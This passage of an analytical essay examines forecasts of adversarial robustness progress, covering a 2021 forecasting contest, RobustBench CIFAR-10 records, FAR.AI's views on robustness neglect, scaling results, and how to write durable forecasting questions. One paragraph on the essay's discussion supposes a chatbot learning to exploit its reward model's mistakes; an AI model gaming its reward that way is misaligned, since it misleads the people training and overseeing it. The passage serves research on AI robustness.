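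Difficulty ranks third as an explanation for how little research there is, because thousands of papers appeared even after the re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020. The evidence that the problem is difficult is still stronger than the evidence for anything else here, and difficulty would rank first as an explanation for slow progress.

The explanation that capability work is better rewarded ranks last, because the citation figures are mostly evidence against it and there is little direct evidence on hiring. A comparison of the careers of robustness and capability researchers could change this ranking, especially if it covered the leading companies, where commercial pressure is probably strongest.

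## Using the effort ratio in forecasts of robustness

The ratio of capability research to robustness research helps a forecaster only if more research brings more progress. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest that covered progress in both capabilities and robustness.

### The 2021 contest

The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best published result on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Three benchmarks measured capabilities, and the fourth measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

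| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | Classifying pictures that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

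Steinhardt found the pattern somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks, because the robustness result fell inside the forecasters' 90% range for that benchmark, while the MATH and MMLU results fell outside theirs.

The MATH result also depended on timing, because Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% on the day the forecasts closed. The record until then was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, MATH would have fallen short of its forecast too.

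### The record since 2022

The RobustBench ranking gives a date for each defence, so the record for later years can be reconstructed. The table shows the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of each year, for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and how many of the 98 defences in RobustBench date from that year.

| Year | Defences | Record at end of year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 1 | 44.0% |
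| 2019 | 18 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 25 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 23 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 17 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 4 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 10 | 73.7% |
| 2025 | 0 | 73.7% |

The 66.6% that decided the contest in 2022 came from a March 2021 paper, published five months before the forecasters started. They had expected a gain of almost four percentage points, but there was none. A paper at ICML 2023 then reached 70.7%, so their forecast came true about a year late. The record was 73.7% in June 2024, June 2025 and April 2026.

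Progress in mathematics, by contrast, was faster than forecast. The forecasters expected 21% on MATH in June 2023 and 52% in June 2025. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the actual result in June 2023 was 69.6%.

### Whether low effort caused the shortfall

Of the 98 defences in the ranking, 40 date from 2021 and 2022. We would expect few from those years if too little work had caused the shortfall of 2022. The count is a rough measure of effort, since some papers contribute several entries and others never reach the ranking, but it gives no sign that researchers had lost interest.

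Low effort is a better explanation for the lack of progress since 2024. No defence in the ranking dates from 2025 or 2026, and much of the field now works on language models. The maintainers may also have added fewer entries, so the lack of defences from 2025 probably overstates the decline.

Another possibility is that the forecast was poor. The record had risen by more than six points during 2020, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have been too optimistic. Hypermind's forecasters also had little reason to work hard, because the $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark covered four years and 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per person per question. When Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts on MATH and MMLU a year later, Hypermind came last. Metaculus, another forecasting site, did best, with predictions about as good as Steinhardt's own.

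Scores can fall short of forecasts even on benchmarks that get plenty of effort. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the actual score was 80.9%. That shortfall is larger than the one on CIFAR-10, although companies often tune their models for SWE-bench Verified. On the survey's other capability benchmarks, forecasters were almost exactly right about two and too pessimistic about two.

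The problem may have been harder than it looked. The gains of 2023 and 2024 came with much larger sets of artificial training images, 50 million and then 300 million. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (ICML 2023) credits image generators, a product of capability research. A forecaster who treats robustness and capability research as competitors would miss this contribution.

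We can't tell from one benchmark how much each of these causes contributed. The RobustBench record on a second benchmark, CIFAR-100, rose from 36.9% in October 2020 to 42.7% in 2023 and then stopped rising. But the same paper produced the 2023 gains on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the two records are not independent. A better test would be to track several robustness benchmarks through a sudden change in effort, such as a large new funding programme, and compare them with benchmarks that the change did not affect.

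### The disagreement over neglect

After the first results, Steinhardt hoped that more people would work on AI safety and alignment so that this work could keep pace with capabilities. The following year, however, FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* called robustness "relatively crowded" and advised researchers to be selective about which projects they took on.

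FAR.AI narrowed the disagreement in a footnote. It thought that people concerned with existential risk had paid robustness comparatively little attention, so topics that mattered to them might still be neglected. Its examples were attacks with no limit on the size of the change, and defences for large language models and for superhuman game-playing programs. This part of the advice has become dated since the field moved to language models. The case for more work on small changes to small images, already weak in 2023, has weakened further.

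FAR.AI preferred a different goal, which it called fault-tolerant alignment: arranging AI systems so that one exploitable part can't ruin the rest, much as a computer administrator limits what each program may do. Progress toward this goal would make the world safer without raising robust accuracy, and would probably not show up in a count of robustness papers.

The essay's odds also depend on how effort will change. FAR.AI thought a solution was more likely after transformative AI (45%) than before it (20%), partly because it expected far more effort by then. It argued that once much of the world economy runs on vulnerable systems, robustness could attract as much money as all of information security does today, and that AI could make the research cheaper. A forecast that holds the present ratio fixed for decades would contradict this argument.

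FAR.AI acknowledged that more money would also help attackers, but cited cryptography as a hopeful precedent. People broke each other's ciphers for centuries, and a US standard cipher introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999, but its 2001 successor has withstood intense scrutiny. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because cipher designers can choose the mathematics they rely on, while image classifiers have to handle whatever people photograph.

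In the online discussion of the essay, one reader doubted that robustness matters as much for training as FAR.AI claimed. A chatbot trained by reward modelling may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reader argued that this is tolerable as long as people keep correcting the reward model, so weak robustness only means training needs more human feedback. The reply was that the extra feedback might be enormous if people have to correct the mistakes one at a time. Neither side had measurements of how the need for feedback grows as models improve, which would do more to settle the question than another count of papers.

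Forecasts about the wider problem have been too optimistic. On Metaculus, 77 people answered *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* In December 2024 their median date was August 2026, and they gave a quarter of the probability to dates before the end of July 2024, which had already passed, presumably because some of them had not updated their forecasts. The median date has now passed too, and the best defence known in April 2026 still failed on a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures against an attacker with strict limits.

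### How robustness scales with computing

Researchers can also make progress by using larger models and more training. FAR.AI proposed comparing how quickly robustness and capabilities improve with scale. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap will widen as systems grow.

Bartoldson and colleagues supplied the robustness half of this comparison for CIFAR-10. They trained classifiers of eight sizes on artificial pictures of varying quality. For pictures of perfect quality, their formula for the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, simplifies to:

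loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α and β are constants that the team fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of what remains, so the gains get smaller. E is what the loss would be with an unlimited model and unlimited data, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. The formula also predicted results for two sets of pictures that the team had not used to fit it.

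Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations to train. Matching people would take 10³⁰, about a billion times as many, and would add 16 percentage points. That is an average of 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing, though the first increases would add more than the last ones.

The capability half is harder to supply for this benchmark, because ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is already close to 100% and can rise almost no further. A partial substitute is to compare the two error rates of the record-holding robust models. Between the leading models of 2018 and 2024, the error rate under attack fell from 56.0% to 26.3%, and the error rate on ordinary pictures fell from 12.9% to 6.3%. Both roughly halved, so robustness did not fall behind on this measure. The comparison is of little use for language models, where the competitions described earlier showed only a weak link between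 capability and robustness.

Part of the model's remaining shortfall from 100% comes from the benchmark. Three members of the team and GPT-4 checked the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best model got wrong. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer matched their labels. Removing these raises the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap between them stays at about 17 points. If the maintainers of a ranking made this correction, the record would rise by almost six points, more than it gained between 2020 and 2023, without any improvement in the models.

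### A worked forecast from the number of papers

Carlini's list and its continuation at Waseda University contain about 16,500 papers and are growing by about 2,900 a year. At that rate, the total will double in 16,500 / 2,900 = 5.7 years.

To turn papers into progress, we need an assumption about returns. A common one is that progress follows the logarithm of the work done so far:

robust accuracy = a + b × log₂(total papers)

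Under this formula, each doubling of the total adds b percentage points. If output stays constant, the next doubling takes 5.7 years and the one after it takes 11.4, so progress slows.

Past results give an estimate of b. Carlini's list had about 1,000 papers at the end of 2019, when the record was 59.5%, and 13,697 in September 2025, when it was 73.7%. The list doubled almost 3.8 times while the record rose by 14.2 points, so b is about 3.8 points per doubling.

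Fitting a curve to two dates doesn't show that the curve is right, so it has to be tested on the years in between. The table assumes that the list grew steadily, by about 2,200 papers a year. The last column shows the result if every paper adds the same amount.

| End of year | Papers (estimate) | Actual record | Logarithm | Straight line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 3,200 | 65.9% | 65.9% | 62.0% |
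| 2021 | 5,500 | 66.6% | 68.7% | 64.5% |
| 2022 | 7,700 | 66.6% | 70.6% | 67.0% |
| 2023 | 9,900 | 71.1% | 72.0% | 69.5% |
| 2024 | 12,100 | 73.7% | 73.1% | 72.0% |

The logarithm misses by 1.5 points on average and the straight line by 1.9. That difference is too small to choose between them, especially with five data points and guessed paper counts. The logarithm's largest miss is four points, in 2022, about the same as the contest forecasters' miss. The logarithm seems the better choice mainly because accuracy can't rise in a straight line forever, and because the scaling results also show diminishing returns.

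Starting from 73.7%, the formula gives a record of 77.5% in 2032 and 81.2% in 2043. If robustness researchers doubled their output today, the ratio of capability papers to robustness papers would fall from about 50 to 25. The list would then triple by 2032, and the record would reach 79.7%. Doubling the effort for almost six years would therefore add only 2.2 points.

If a list has always contained only half of all robustness papers, the missing half changes *a* but not the forecast, because the forecast uses the logarithm of the count. The forecast depends on how fast the stock of robustness work grows, not on whether the present ratio is 50 or 100. A list that gradually includes more off-topic papers, or misses more relevant ones, would still distort the forecast.

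The weakest part of the calculation is the link between the papers and the benchmark. A paper on jailbreaking a chatbot adds one to the list but can't improve a classifier of small pictures. Many of the new papers are like this, so 77.5% is probably too high, and about 76% seems a more reasonable central forecast for 2032. The upper tail should be long, because AI agents that run experiments by themselves could produce years of work in a short time. FAR.AI's argument about cheaper research also supports a long upper tail.

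### Writing a question that survives its source

Forecasting questions often fail because their source changes. Prieto (2023) reported in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 of 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, though some of the others were not yet due. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) was due to resolve in August 2025 and was still unresolved in October. One question in the 2025 survey became void because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. The score for a computer-use benchmark rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis.

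Sources on robustness have the same trouble. Carlini's list stopped, and CSET's clusters dissolved before the study that used them came out. Even the apparently simple question of the CIFAR-10 record has several answers:

- **Later attacks can lower a score.** A defence of June 2024 scored 75.3% on AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, which would have been a record. A stronger attack cut it to 73.1%. An earlier defence, from NeurIPS 2021, fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. Had its first score counted in June 2022, robustness would have beaten the contest forecast.
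- **Rankings admit different defences.** HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* includes a defence with 82.6%. It relies on randomness, and RobustBench excludes such defences because they often only make gradients harder to use.
- **Copies go out of date.** CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* still gave 71.1% as the best result in 2026.
- **The best result of a year may not be the record.** Carlini once tested a language model by asking it to extract the best defence of each year from a copy of the ranking. In that copy, the best defence of 2024 had 69.7%, below the 71.1% from 2023.

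A question about the record should therefore define the measurement and use the ranking only as a convenient place to look it up. One version would ask: "What will be the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, among models published by 31 December 2028?" It needs four further rules:

1. The score is the lowest that any published attack has achieved against the model, and the question resolves on 30 June 2029, so that other researchers have six months to try.
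2. RobustBench's entry rules on the day the question opens apply throughout. The author of the question saves a copy of them.
3. All 10,000 original test pictures count, even if the ranking later removes the invalid ones.
4. If nobody maintains the ranking any more, a named person runs AutoAttack on the five published models with the highest claimed scores and checks for stronger attacks in the literature.

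Questions about research effort need a different safeguard, because the method of counting is likely to change. They should ask about the change between two years, and whoever resolves them should count both years again with the same method. Suppose a classifier used in 2026 finds that 1.5% of conference papers in 2025 were about robustness. By 2029 that classifier is no longer available, and a newer one finds 2.0% for 2028. Comparing the two figures suggests that the share grew by 33%. If the newer classifier finds 1.8% for 2025, the share grew by only 11%.

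Whoever writes such a question should publish the inclusion rule and a set of hand-labelled papers when the question opens, so that anyone can check a replacement classifier against them. If a conference closes or merges with another, the count should exclude its papers for both years. As with any trend, someone also needs to check a sample from each year by hand.

Someone who mainly cares about AI agents should ask about attacks on agents, because a CIFAR-10 record could rise while agents remain easy to exploit. The success rate in a repeated prompt injection competition would be a more relevant measure, provided that the organisers keep the tasks, the number of attempts and the attackers' access the same. The question should count successful attacks in tests rather than reported incidents, since a system may go unexploited only because nobody has tried, as another reader of FAR.AI's essay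 pointed out.

Choosing the forecasters probably matters less than writing the question well. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on long-term risks, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters, who have proven forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.
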